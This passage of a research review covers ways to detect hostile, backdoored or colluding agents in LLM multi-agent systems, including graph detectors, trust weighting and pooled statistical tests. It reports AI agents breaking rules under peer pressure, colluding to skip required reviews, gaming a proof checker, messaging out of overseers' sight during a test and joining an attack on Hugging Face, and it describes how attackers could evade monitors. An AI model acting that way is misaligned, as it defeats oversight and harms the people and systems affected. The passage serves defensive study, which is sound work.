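Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, designed XG-Guard to catch small changes in wording that a message embedding can miss. This unsupervised detector describes each agent at the sentence and token levels. It compares the agents with the theme of the discussion, which it updates as the discussion moves on, and combines the scores from the two levels. It also calculates each token's contribution to an agent's score, so an operator can see which words made the agent look suspicious.

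The changing theme should help when the whole task changes, because the theme moves with the group. For the same reason, once most agents argue for D, D may become the theme and the agents still defending C may stand out.

XG-Guard's results weaken the case for relying on labelled attacks. The December 2025 version of the paper reports that XG-Guard performed about as well as supervised methods in four settings: prompt attacks on maths questions, tool attacks on InjecAgent, and two kinds of memory attack. A single trained model worked across different networks and attack types, and it also defended groups of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B agents.

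XG-Guard's theme follows the dialogue, so it could in principle score agents while they are still talking. But its comparisons vary the type of attack, the network and the model, not the round in which an agent turns hostile, so they can't be used to estimate how soon it would detect agent 6.

### Comparing agents with their roles

An agent can also stand out by doing something its role does not allow. He, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed SentinelAgent to detect this. It starts with a graph of all the interactions that the multi-agent system's design permits, with both agents and tools as nodes. During a run, it builds a second graph of the messages and tool calls that actually occur. An LLM examines single agents, the links between them and whole paths through the graph. Examining paths helps when each step seems harmless but the sequence does damage, for example when one agent passes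 a malicious instruction to another that has access to private files.

SentinelAgent runs alongside the agents and can raise an alert, rewrite a message or negotiate with the agent that misbehaved. The researchers tested it on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose system, and report that it detected unauthorised tool use, manipulated prompts and collusion. Two case studies can show that an approach is workable, but they can't replace detection and false positive rates measured over many runs. The method also seems poorly suited to a debate, because agent 6 can argue for D without using a forbidden tool or contacting a new agent.

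*MAStitch* (Vaknin, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) uses two LLM analysers and no graph model. The first compares the log of one agent's turn with that agent's role, task and tools, and scores how far the agent departed from the behaviour expected of that configuration. The second uses the findings for all the agents to estimate how likely it is that the whole system is compromised. A high score from either analyser raises an alarm.

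MAStitch was tested on applications such as a trip planner, a game builder and an estate agency, with test sets of 200 logs, half of them anomalous. On average across the six types of threat in the main results, it detected 88 percent of the anomalous logs and flagged 7.8 percent of the benign ones. The false positive rate ranged from zero, for attacks that break the output format or waste resources, to 31 percent for insecure code.

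The misinformation attack is the most relevant to a debate. MAStitch detected 71 percent of these attacks, its lowest detection rate, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. A single LLM with a suitable prompt detected 92 percent but flagged 10 percent of benign logs. The better choice depends on how harmful false alarms are and how common attacks are. If one run in 100 were under attack, MAStitch's average rates would produce about nine false alarms for every attack it detected.

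Vaknin and colleagues tested MAStitch on stored logs, although they call it a real-time system. It took about 13 seconds and 60,000 tokens per log on average. It analyses a turn only after the agent has finished it, so the alarm might come after other agents have read the message, as with Google's service. They measured how well MAStitch classifies logs, but not how it affects the accuracy of the agents' work.

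### Tracing influence back from the final answer

In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (first posted in October 2025, with a later version published at ICML 2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues look at how agents respond to each other. Their method needs no training. After a discussion, a separate LLM reads each message with the recipient's next output and scores the pair 1 if the recipient agreed, −1 if it disagreed and 0 if it was neutral. On 50 examples, these scores matched human judgements 98 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 96 percent with DeepSeek-V3.

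The method then works backwards. In the last round, an agent has a contribution of 1 if its answer matches the group's final answer and −1 if it does not. For every earlier round,

S(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ gᵢⱼ S(j)

where k is the number of agents that read agent i's message, gᵢⱼ is the agreement score for reader j, and S(j) is that reader's contribution in the next round. An agent therefore gets credit for persuading agents that helped to produce the final answer, and also for being rejected by agents that opposed it.

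Suppose agent 6 had argued for D from the beginning and persuaded nobody. The final answer is C, so agents 1 to 5 start with a contribution of 1 and agent 6 with −1. One round earlier, all five readers rejected agent 6's message, so it receives (−1) × 1 = −1 from each. Agent 1's message receives 1 from each of the four honest readers that agreed with it, and (−1) × (−1) = 1 from agent 6, which rejected it. The same pattern holds in every earlier round.

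Finally, the method averages each agent's contributions over the rounds and calculates its average distance from the other agents. It flags an agent if this distance is at least 1.5. Here agent 6's distance is 2 and each honest agent's is 0.4, so the method flags only agent 6 and removes its messages.

Working backwards through the whole chain of influence helps identify attackers. When Wu and colleagues used only the raw agreement scores, the share of attackers they identified fell by 6 to 8 percentage points.

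They also ran other defences on the same questions, so the results can be compared directly. The table covers GPT-4o agents answering MMLU questions on five subjects. The flat group has five equal agents, and the hierarchical group has five agents that answer and two that review. AgentXposed is the detector from *Who's the Mole?*.

| Condition | Correct answers, flat (%) | Correct answers, hierarchical (%) | Attackers identified, flat (%) | Attackers identified, hierarchical (%) |
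|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.4 | 88.7 | – | – |
| Attack, no defence | 76.3 | 78.6 | – | – |
| AgentXposed | 82.5 | 82.0 | – | – |
| G-Safeguard | 83.7 | 85.5 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| Contribution backpropagation | 85.4 | 87.5 | 90.7 | 93.3 |

Contribution backpropagation beats G-Safeguard by only about two percentage points in correct answers. Its advantage is much larger when attackers imitate honest agents' messages and subtly change their meaning. Against this attack, G-Safeguard's identification rate fell to 83 percent in the flat group and 81 percent in the hierarchical one, while contribution backpropagation reached 95 and 94 percent. This fits the concern that a supervised detector learns how particular attackers write.

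Wu and colleagues do not report a false positive rate either, but they did test the defences without an attacker. Contribution backpropagation changed accuracy from 90 to 89 percent in the flat group and from 87 to 89 percent in the hierarchical one. Removing honest agents by mistake therefore did little harm on these questions, perhaps because the other agents could usually answer correctly without them.

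The method is sensitive to its threshold. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 1.7 cut the identification rate to 47 percent. Judging from the formula, the right threshold also seems to depend on the size of the group and the number of attackers. If two attackers in a group of five always oppose the other three, each attacker has a distance of exactly 1.5, so any threshold above 1.5 would miss both.

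The method does not solve the problem of persuaded neighbours. If four of the six agents argue for D throughout a discussion and the group's final answer is D, the two agents that defend C have an average distance of 1.6, so the method would remove them. With three agents on each side, every agent has an average distance of 1.2, so the method would remove none of them.

According to the ICML summary, the method identifies the attacker after the discussion has ended. By then, every agent has read everything the attacker wrote. The operator can still remove the attacker's messages and repair the result, and the extra work adds only about 10 percent to the running time.

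### When an agent turns midway

A few of these studies come closer to agent 6's behaviour. Zhou, Wang and Yang also tested an attack that corrupted all messages in transit to one agent between rounds 1 and 2. GUARDIAN's detection rate ranged from 71 to 95 percent across benchmarks. The change was sudden, but it affected the messages the agent received rather than the agent itself, and it came after only one clean round.

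Wu and colleagues gave some attackers a description of the network, the scoring method and their neighbours' current scores. These attackers could alternate between right and wrong answers to avoid detection. The identification rate fell to 81 or 82 percent, and the agents answered 83 to 85 percent of questions correctly. The method therefore still works reasonably well against attackers that are sometimes honest. However, each discussion had only three rounds, so an attacker had very little time to build a good record. In a separate test, the researchers varied which agents were under attack during the experiment. Because the method starts afresh with each question, this test does not show that it can detect an agent that turns partway through a question.

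MAStitch's tests included a backdoor that changed an agent's behaviour when triggered. MAStitch detected 86 percent of the backdoor logs with a false positive rate of 1 percent, which is encouraging for detecting sleeper agents. But the test covered only whether each log as a whole was anomalous, so the results don't show how long detection takes after the behaviour changes.

Contribution backpropagation could miss an agent that behaves honestly for several rounds before it switches. In the running example, agent 6 produces 11 outputs, four of them before it switches. If it persuades nobody, its contribution is 1 in the four honest rounds and −1 in the other seven, an average of −0.27. Its distance from the others is then 1.27, which is below the 1.5 threshold, so the method would miss it even with the whole debate available. Agent 6 would have to turn hostile by round 2 for the method to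 catch it.

An operator could avoid this by scoring only recent rounds and treating the majority's current answer as the final one. With a window of two rounds, the method would flag agent 6 at the end of round 5, a delay of one round. Alternatively, the monitor could pass each agent's distance from the others to a sequential test such as CUSUM. Neither version has published results, and neither could distinguish agent 6 from an honest agent that found a mistake in round 4 and held out alone for two rounds.

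## Telling coordinated manipulation from contagion and honest agreement

Several agents may shift together for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. Suppose agents 2, 4 and 6 have all moved from C to D by round 6 of the example debate. If an attacker controls all three, the operator should limit them all. If agent 6 persuaded the other two, the operator should start with agent 6. If all three found the same new document, and it is genuine and supports D, the operator should leave them alone.

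### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what a monitor would probably observe in each case. An isolated copy is a second instance of an agent, and it receives no messages from the agent's peers.

| Explanation | Timing | Order | Messages | Answer from an isolated copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated group | Often the same round | Unrelated to who read whom | May share wording or odd claims | D with the agent's own instructions and memory, C with clean ones |
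| Influence from one agent | At least one round after the first agent | Follows the network | Repeat the first agent's reasons | C |
| Shared new evidence | When each agent receives the evidence | Follows access to the evidence | Cite the same source | D if the copy receives the evidence, otherwise C |

The order of the switches can rule out contagion, because an agent cannot respond to an argument it has not read. In the star network with agent 6 on a leaf, the other leaves cannot see agent 6's argument for D before round 6. If agent 4 switches to D in round 5, it must have had another reason. The order is less informative in a fully connected network, where every agent reads agent 6 at the same time.

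A coordinated group and a shared document can both make agents switch in the same round, so the monitor also has to check what the agents had read. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to trick the proof checker, and others learned the trick from private messages and from a shared library of accepted proofs. A monitor that logged only the messages would have missed part of this spread.

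Influence can also take a long time to show. Techno-Science's *Ces agents IA repèrent le piège… puis tombent quand même dedans* describes an experiment in which researchers attacked 80 agents in eight virtual worlds over 16 days. In one case, agents saved a malicious address in memory and visited it about 46 hours later. A monitor that looked only for switches soon after a message would not connect the two events.

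An attacker who controls several agents can stagger their switches to imitate contagion. Agent 6 might move in round 4, agent 4 in round 5 and agent 2 in round 6. The size of each move can help distinguish this from real contagion. With the weights used earlier, the opinion model predicts that an honest agent will give D a probability of about 0.11 after reading agent 6 once. If agent 4 jumps to 0.85, its residual is 0.74. But honest LLM agents sometimes jump too, so one such residual is weak evidence of collusion.

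Isolated copies of agent 4 are more informative. The operator could run two copies without any peer messages, one with agent 4's current instructions and memory and the other with clean ones. If only the first copy answers D, something in its instructions or memory favours D. If both answer C, agent 4 probably got D from its peers. The operator would have to remove any notes about the debate from the copied memory, and should ask each copy several times, because the same model often gives different answers to the same hard question.

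This test can fail in several ways. A compromised agent may have instructions to answer honestly whenever no peers are present. A backdoor in the model's weights will also be in the clean copy. A forged document may convince every copy that reads it. The agents are then honest but wrong, and the operator needs to check the document.

### An honest agent that changes its mind

Suppose agent 6 notices in round 4 that everyone has misread a word in the question and that D is correct. Its probability for D jumps by 0.80, although no peer has argued for D. It now disagrees with all five neighbours. CUSUM, the opinion residual and a comparison with neighbours could all flag it, as they would an attacker. If agent 6 then persuades agents 2 and 4, its influence spreads as an attacker's would.

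No statistic based only on the agents' movements can separate these cases, so the operator has to examine the argument. An honest correction often includes something others can check, such as a misread word, a step in a calculation or a passage in a document. The monitor could give that claim to a clean copy without saying which agent made it or how many agents agree. But a clever false argument may convince the clean copy too, so it's better to redo the calculation or open the document where possible. Known-answer checks after the alarm can add evidence about whether the agent is generally reliable.

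Honest dissent matters most when the majority is wrong. Kumari reports that some agents in the DeepMind study examined the suspicious proofs, warned others, filed complaints and suggested fixes. Once the trick had spread widely, a monitor that looked for unusual agents could have flagged the ones reporting the problem.

When one agent switches alone, a sensible first response is therefore to check its reason while letting it keep speaking with somewhat less influence. If it gives no reason, or its reason fails the check, the case for restricting it becomes much stronger.

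### Check Point's experiment

Agents can adopt each other's opinions without hearing any argument. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes groups, starting with 50 agents, that had to choose between two arbitrary opinions labelled with random letters. At each step, one agent saw everyone's current choice and chose again. Groups running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both now old models, always ended in full agreement. Agents can therefore reach a consensus even when neither opinion is more correct than the other.

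In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes a more recent experiment by Check Point, the security company where he is a research engineer. One agent, running on an unnamed frontier model, had to complete a financial report, but the file it needed was in a folder that its instructions told it not to open. To obey, it had to admit it was stuck and ask for help.

Ten teammates posted updates on a shared board, which the agent checked before every step. The researchers scripted all the teammates' messages so they could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. They also adjusted the scenario, aiming for the agent to break the rule about half the time without any pressure. It did so 33 percent of the time in the early tests and 44 percent in the main experiment.

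In the main experiment, some teammates agreed to obey the rule and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to join them.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| **Early tests** | |
| No pressure | 33% |
| Teammates insist that the restriction no longer applies | 11% |
| Teammates argue that the benefits outweigh the costs | 9% |
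| A teammate asks for a favour in return for earlier help | 17% |
| One teammate reverses | 48% |
| **Main experiment** | |
| No teammate reverses | 44% |
| Four teammates reverse | 74% |
| Eight teammates reverse | 98% |

Silent reversals worked, but direct arguments backfired. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal after initial agreement looks like a response to new information, whereas arguing for a violation from the start is easier to recognise as pressure. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the initial agreement, which would require a condition in which the same number of teammates reported opening the file without first promising not to. The insisting teammates did claim that several of them had already read the file, but they also pushed the agent to accept that the rule had changed.

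The agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had reversed, and it never named a teammate as the reason. It gave no explanation in about 90 percent of these cases, and in the rest it cited an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied. A monitor therefore can't rely on asking an agent why it changed.

Comparing whole sets of runs reveals more. With eight reversals, the violation rate was 54 percentage points above the baseline, so the reversals must have caused at least 55 percent of the violations in that condition, though the comparison does not show which ones. For a single agent, the operator could rerun the same step many times with and without the teammates' reversals and compare the violation rates.

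The 98 percent figure is a poor guide to other settings, because the researchers chose a situation in which the agent was undecided. Four reversals multiplied the odds of a violation by about 3.6, and eight by about 62. If the same factors applied to an agent that normally broke a rule in 1 percent of runs, the rate would rise to about 4 percent with four reversals and 39 percent with eight. These rates are not forecasts, but they show how much the result depends on the agent's baseline.

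@IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*, which dates the publication to 12 October 2026, also cautions that the study used one model in one controlled scenario. Check Point has a commercial interest in the result. Laurmaa's article recommends checking agents' actions from outside the model and ends by promoting the company's product, which does this. That does not make the numbers wrong, but independent researchers should repeat the experiment with several named models.

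The experiment tested only one agent, so it measured how that agent responds to a group, not how a change spreads through the group. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones. This suggests that a chain reaction is possible, but only an experiment in which all the agents can influence each other would show how far it would spread.

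Direct pressure also works on some models. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the company AE Studio in which coding agents had to protect a secret token. On a forum, 24 other agents offered them the solution to their task in return for the token and demanded that they run a setup script. Across 181 trials, the coding agents gave up the token in 15 percent and ran the script in 24 percent, compared with 2 percent and zero on ordinary forums. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials. These results don't contradict Check Point's, because the agents on the forum offered a trade rather than an argument. A monitor should therefore look for both open pressure and quiet reversals.

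### How behaviour spread in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them began leaving messages for each other in shared software storage. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed how this happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

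The message board grew from a single request on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that considered its task impossible asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. On 11 July, one agent reported a breakthrough against Hugging Face, and another reproduced it and posted the result. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose rapidly from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. Agents that first found the board during this period joined very quickly.

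This pattern looks like contagion, and some of the agents' reasoning supports this. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Check Point's agent never gave such a reason. However, the first agent's remark appeared in its reasoning, so a monitor that sees only messages and explanations might have missed it.

Some agents also deliberately coordinated others. While one such agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board, and other agents passed its assignments on. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Other agents later coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into separate lines of work. These coordinators emerged from a group of agents with similar goals and were not planted by an outside attacker.

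Most agents joined without being ordered to. Wijk and colleagues used an LLM to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The LLM labelled 97 as seeking access to the test's scoring system or information about it, 25 as having an assignment or following a division of labour, and 21 as trying to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, so the figures are approximate.

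The agents' behaviour also had a common cause that predated the board. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI also found that some agents had used improvised communication channels during training and that training had reinforced this behaviour. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model.

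All these causes operated at once, and the data cannot show how much each contributed. The 90 percent figure covers only agents on the board, most of which had unsolved tasks. To separate the effects of the board and the tasks, researchers would have to compare agents on the same tasks with and without access to the board. Check Point made that kind of comparison, but with scripted peers.

One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and decided to stay out. A monitor that treated the majority as normal might well have flagged that agent rather than the hundreds that joined.

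### Cooperation without an agreement

Agents can break a rule together without discussing it. The Polish newspaper article *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, in Rzeczpospolita, describes an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech. Pairs of agents completed ten tasks and judged each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the logs averaged 5,289 characters and each agent could send at most 1,000 per turn. Both agents earned points for correct verdicts, and most of the work was correct, so they could gain points by accepting it unseen.

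The researchers found collusion in 94 percent of the sequences, but how it started varied by model. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually negotiated openly. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent often broke the rule first and the other followed. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually decided to ignore the rule without saying anything to each other. In that case, a monitor would detect two agents with the same model and the same incentive switching together, with no messages about it and no attacker.

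Agents may also do the reverse and talk about a plan without ever carrying it out. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Colosseum* that an audit needs evidence of collusive actions, not just discussion. Their framework measures whether some of the agents coordinated to pursue a hidden goal and how much this harmed the original task. In a debate, an equivalent audit would measure whether the suspected group changed the final answer, not only whether its members praised each other's arguments. Agents that secretly cooperate could also vouch for one another, which is a particular problem for defences such as DynaTrust that use agents as jurors.

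### Pooling evidence across agents

If each member of a group shifts only a little, tests of individual agents may all miss the change. A pooled test combines the agents' scores. Each score must measure movement towards the same answer, here D, so that random movements in opposite directions cancel out.

Suppose there are n agents, each with a standardised score zᵢ, and that the scores of any two honest agents have a correlation of ρ. The pooled score is

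Z = Σ zᵢ / √(n + n(n−1)ρ)

The denominator is the standard deviation of the total when all agents are honest. Each agent adds 1 to the variance, and each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs adds ρ.

A shift of one standard deviation is unremarkable in a single agent. If eight independent agents each shift by that much, dividing their total of 8 by √8 gives a pooled score of 2.8. Honest agents would score this high by chance about 0.2 percent of the time, assuming normally distributed scores.

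If the agents normally have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they share a model, the denominator rises to √(8 + 56 × 0.3), or 4.98, and the pooled score falls to 1.6. Honest agents would score at least that high about 5 percent of the time, because they tend to shift together anyway.

Ignoring the correlation would cause many false alarms. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1 percent for independent agents. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the operator assumes it is zero, the rate is about 9 percent. Adding more agents has limited benefit, because with a correlation of 0.3, a shift of one standard deviation in every agent can never produce a pooled score above 1.83.

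Correlation is useful, however, when only some of the agents shift. Suppose two of the eight move by two standard deviations and the other six don't move. The monitor can subtract the average of the six from the average of the two, which removes any movement that all eight have in common. The score is 2.4 if the agents are independent but 2.9 if their correlation is 0.3. If the two agents aren't identified in advance, the monitor has to check all 28 pairs. The Bonferroni correction then requires a score of about 2.9 to keep the overall false positive rate below 5 percent, so the shift would be just large enough to detect with a correlation of 0.3.

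E-processes can pool evidence across agents without estimating the correlation between them. If each agent's capital has an expected value of at most 1 when the agents are honest, so does the average over all eight, whatever the dependence between them. The monitor can raise an alarm when that average reaches 20. This test is cautious, since even if every agent has a capital of 10, the average is only 10 and there is no alarm. Multiplying the eight values would give 100 million, but that is valid only if the agents' scores are independent.

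A pooled alarm shows that the group has moved, but the likely causes depend on the baseline. If the scores measure raw changes in belief, ordinary persuasion can trigger the alarm. If they are opinion residuals, honest followers should contribute much less, so the likely causes are a coordinated group, shared evidence, a model update or a poor baseline.

### Similarity networks

Researchers who study coordinated social-media accounts often look for accounts that behave too much alike. In 2021, Diogo Pacheco and colleagues described a general method. They choose a trace of behaviour, such as the links an account shares, the order of its hashtags or the times at which it posts. They then calculate how similar each pair of accounts is on that trace, usually giving more weight to rare traces than to popular ones, and connect the pairs whose similarity is unusually high. Groups of connected accounts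 are candidates for coordination.

The method relies on independent people rarely doing the same unusual thing at the same time, but agents that share a model may do so quite often. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, one agent created a personal mailbox on the message board, and another came up with the same idea about five hours later. Wijk and colleagues believe that the second agent had not copied the first.

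How unusual a similarity score is for message text depends on the baseline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the similarity between messages from unrelated people averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A pair with a similarity of 0.60 would be ten standard deviations above average. If honest copies of one model average 0.85 with the same standard deviation, two identical messages would be only three standard deviations above average. With 15 pairs in a six-agent debate, a threshold of two standard deviations above the honest average would flag about one honest pair every three rounds.

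Timing has the same weakness. Suppose each honest agent switches its answer without prompting from peers in one debate out of ten, and the switch is equally likely to fall in any of the debate's ten rounds. If the agents switch independently, the chance that a particular pair switches in the same round of a given debate is 1 in 1,000. Over 50 debates, the chance that any of the 15 pairs does so at least three times is about 1 in 3,000. Under the assumption of independence, three matching switches by one pair would be strong evidence of coordination.

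But copies of one model may all find the same questions difficult. If they all switch on the same tenth of the questions, and only the round is random, a given pair will match in 1 debate out of 100. The chance that some pair will match at least three times in 50 debates could then be as high as one in five, so finding such a pair would be weak evidence of coordination.

Social networks also provide far more data. A researcher may have months of posts from thousands of accounts, while a debate has a handful of agents and perhaps ten rounds. An operator would therefore have to pool data on the same agents from many debates, which works only if the agents keep their identities and an attacker controls the same ones each time.

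The method should carry over better if the operator replaces the usual baseline with clean copies. For each debate, the operator would give several of them the same question, documents and peer messages as the suspects. If the suspects resemble each other no more than the clean copies do, their similarity is not evidence of coordination. Rare details are the best traces to compare. If agents 4 and 6 cite the same non-existent study and none of 20 clean copies does, a shared instruction is a more likely explanation than a shared model. The operator would still have to check that neither agent had read the claim in the other's messages.

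## Updating trust and reducing an agent's influence

If a monitor gives the operator reason to suspect an agent, the operator can lower the trust weight that the other agents give it. In the opinion model, the operator just chooses a smaller number. But an LLM has no setting for how much it trusts a particular speaker, so the operator has to apply the lower weight by changing what the listeners read or how the system combines their answers.

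### How a trust weight acts on an LLM

One option is to give less reliable agents less weight. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) gives each agent a score based on its performance on earlier questions. The system then either averages the agents' outputs, weighted by these scores, or passes the scores to a trusted LLM that writes the final answer.

A weighted average always applies the weights, but only when the final answers are combined, so it doesn't stop an agent from persuading others beforehand. Suppose agents 2, 4 and 6 finish on D and the other three on C. With equal weights, the vote is tied. If agent 6's vote has a weight of only 0.1, C wins by 3 to 2.1. But if agent 6 has also persuaded agent 3 to choose D, D wins by 3 to 2 even if agent 6's own vote has zero weight.

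Another option is to filter messages before other agents read them, as G-Safeguard does when it cuts a flagged agent's links. This prevents further persuasion regardless of how the listeners behave. But filtering blocks a message entirely, so if agent 6 is right about D, the others will never see its argument.

The operator can also write the weight into the listener's prompt. Abedini and colleagues do this by attaching a label such as "TRUST_WEIGHT=0.650" to each incoming message. They instruct each agent to use trust as the main criterion, which means ranking its peers by trust, adding up the trust behind each answer, and following the most trusted agents rather than the majority. The listener still sees every argument, and the operator can adjust the weight gradually.

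However, the label is only an instruction, and a model may follow it imperfectly. No calculation ensures that a speaker with a weight of 0.3 has half as much influence on a listener as one with a weight of 0.6. The instructions can also be hard to carry out. For example, Abedini and colleagues ask each agent to include itself in the ranking, although agents cannot see their own weights.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM agents use trust scores well. Five agents negotiated a series of projects, and each deal needed four of the five votes. One agent had a secret goal of making the talks fail. After each negotiation, the agents rated each other and carried the scores into the next one.

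The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations, but this alone did not significantly improve their results. Trust scores raised the agreement rate, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the prompt also explained how to use them. An accurate weight may therefore not have the intended effect, so an operator should measure how far the listeners' beliefs move when the weight changes.

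### Trust from questions with known answers

Abedini and colleagues tested three ways of setting trust. All three rely on a central owner who knows the answers to some questions and scores each agent's round-0 answer.

In the warm-up scheme, the agents first answer ten questions that do not count towards the main test. An agent's trust is the square of its accuracy, so 80 percent correct gives a trust of 0.64 and 60 percent gives 0.36. The owner then freezes these values.

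The sparse scheme has no warm-up. Every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner scores a random 20 percent of the questions in the main test, so that an attacker cannot predict which ones count. For each scored question, the error e is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the agent's current trust T. The owner smooths this error and uses the result to update the trust, which must stay between 0 and 1:

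ẽ ← 0.8 ẽ + 0.2 e

T ← T + 0.4 ẽ

The smoothing limits the effect of one mistake, but it also slows the response. Trust in an agent that always answers wrongly falls from 0.5 to 0.46 after one scored question, 0.12 after five and zero after seven. It takes about 35 questions on average to reach seven scored ones.

The combined scheme starts with the warm-up values and then makes sparse updates.

The researchers tested the schemes on five models. In every test, the attacker was very stubborn and persuasive, and the honest agents were moderately so. The static attacker is hostile throughout, while the adaptive one answers the warm-up questions correctly before turning hostile. The table shows the attack success rates, averaged over the three network positions and both question sets.

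| Model | No defence | Sparse, static attacker | Warm-up, static attacker | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Combined, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

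Warm-up trust worked well against the static attacker, which should have zero accuracy in the warm-up and therefore receive zero trust. Ministral-3-14B still had an attack success rate of 0.21. Part of this is probably ordinary instability, since its rate was about 0.13 even with no attacker, but the model may also have followed the trust instructions less reliably.

Putting a trust weight in the prompt can protect the leaves of a star from a hostile hub, which lowering trust cannot do in the opinion model. A real LLM can keep its own answer when told that its only neighbour has a trust of zero. With GPT-5 mini, attacks from the hub had a success rate of about 0.39 without a defence. With warm-up trust, the average over all three positions was only 0.02, so the rate for the hub must have fallen below 0.08.

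Abedini and colleagues write that the attack success rate fell for every model, but their own results show that it rose from 0.10 to 0.16 for MiniMax-M2.5 with sparse updates. They do not explain the increase. A single result of this size may be due to chance, but an operator should still test the scheme on the model it plans to use.

### What the adaptive attacker exploits

For every model tested, the adaptive attack succeeded more often against frozen trust than against no defence. The undefended rates come from the static attacker, but the comparison is fair because the two attackers differ only during the warm-up, which has no effect without a trust scheme.

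The attacker can get all ten warm-up questions right and receive a trust of 1.0. If the honest agents get 80 percent right, they receive only 0.64. In a fully connected network of six agents, each honest agent has four honest peers and would then give the attacker 28 percent of its trust, compared with 20 percent under equal trust. With the coefficients used earlier, the opinion model predicts that this would raise the attacker's share of the final opinion only from 0.54 to 0.61.

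The measured effect was much larger, with the attack success rate for GPT-OSS-120B rising from 0.09 to 0.95. A likely reason is that listeners are prompted to follow the highest-ranked agents rather than the majority, so a small lead in trust can have a large effect. Sarker and colleagues' results suggest that agents need explicit guidance to use trust, but stronger guidance increases the damage that a misplaced score can do. An operator could reduce this risk by capping the trust any agent can earn.

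Sparse updates helped a lot after a compromised warm-up. For Qwen3-235B, they reduced the rate from 0.61 to 0.08, compared with 0.22 without a defence. But the combined scheme still left the system more vulnerable to this attacker than no defence for three of the five models: GPT-5 mini (0.35, against 0.19 undefended), GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5.

Part of the remaining damage occurs because trust updates slowly. If an attacker starts with a trust of 1.0 and then always answers wrongly, its trust falls to 0.92 after one scored question, 0.78 after two and 0.61 after three. It therefore stays above an honest agent with a trust of 0.64 until the third scored question, which is about 15 questions in total. If the attack succeeded at the frozen-trust rate for 15 of 100 questions and at the static warm-up rate for the rest, its overall success rate would be about 0.16 for GPT-OSS-120B, close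 to the measured 0.15, but only 0.14 for GPT-5 mini. Slow updating alone therefore does not seem to explain GPT-5 mini's result.

Abedini and colleagues suggest that the sparse scheme alone would resist the adaptive attacker, since the scheme has no warm-up to exploit. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The attacker could still give correct answers until its trust was high, although it would not know when its answers counted.

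A more serious gap is that all three schemes score only round-0 answers. Agent 6 in the running example answers C in round 0 and switches to D in round 4. If the owner scored that question, agent 6's correct round-0 answer would raise its trust. It could do the same on every question and reach full trust while misleading the others. Random scoring would not help, because every round-0 answer would be correct. The owner would have to score later answers too, but by then the attacker may have persuaded honest agents to give wrong answers.

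The schemes also need an owner who can set trust for everyone. Abedini and colleagues otherwise study open networks without a central authority, and they acknowledge that adding an owner changes their threat model. The owner must also know the correct answers to a fifth of the questions. This is easy in a benchmark, but in practice the owner would have to mix in test questions that agents could not distinguish from real work. Even then, an attacker that cares about only one decision could answer everything else honestly.

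### DynaTrust

Li and colleagues' DynaTrust audits the instructions that agents send each other instead of relying on known answers. A small LLM first checks every instruction. Those it classifies as harmless with high confidence go through immediately, and a jury of other agents examines the rest.

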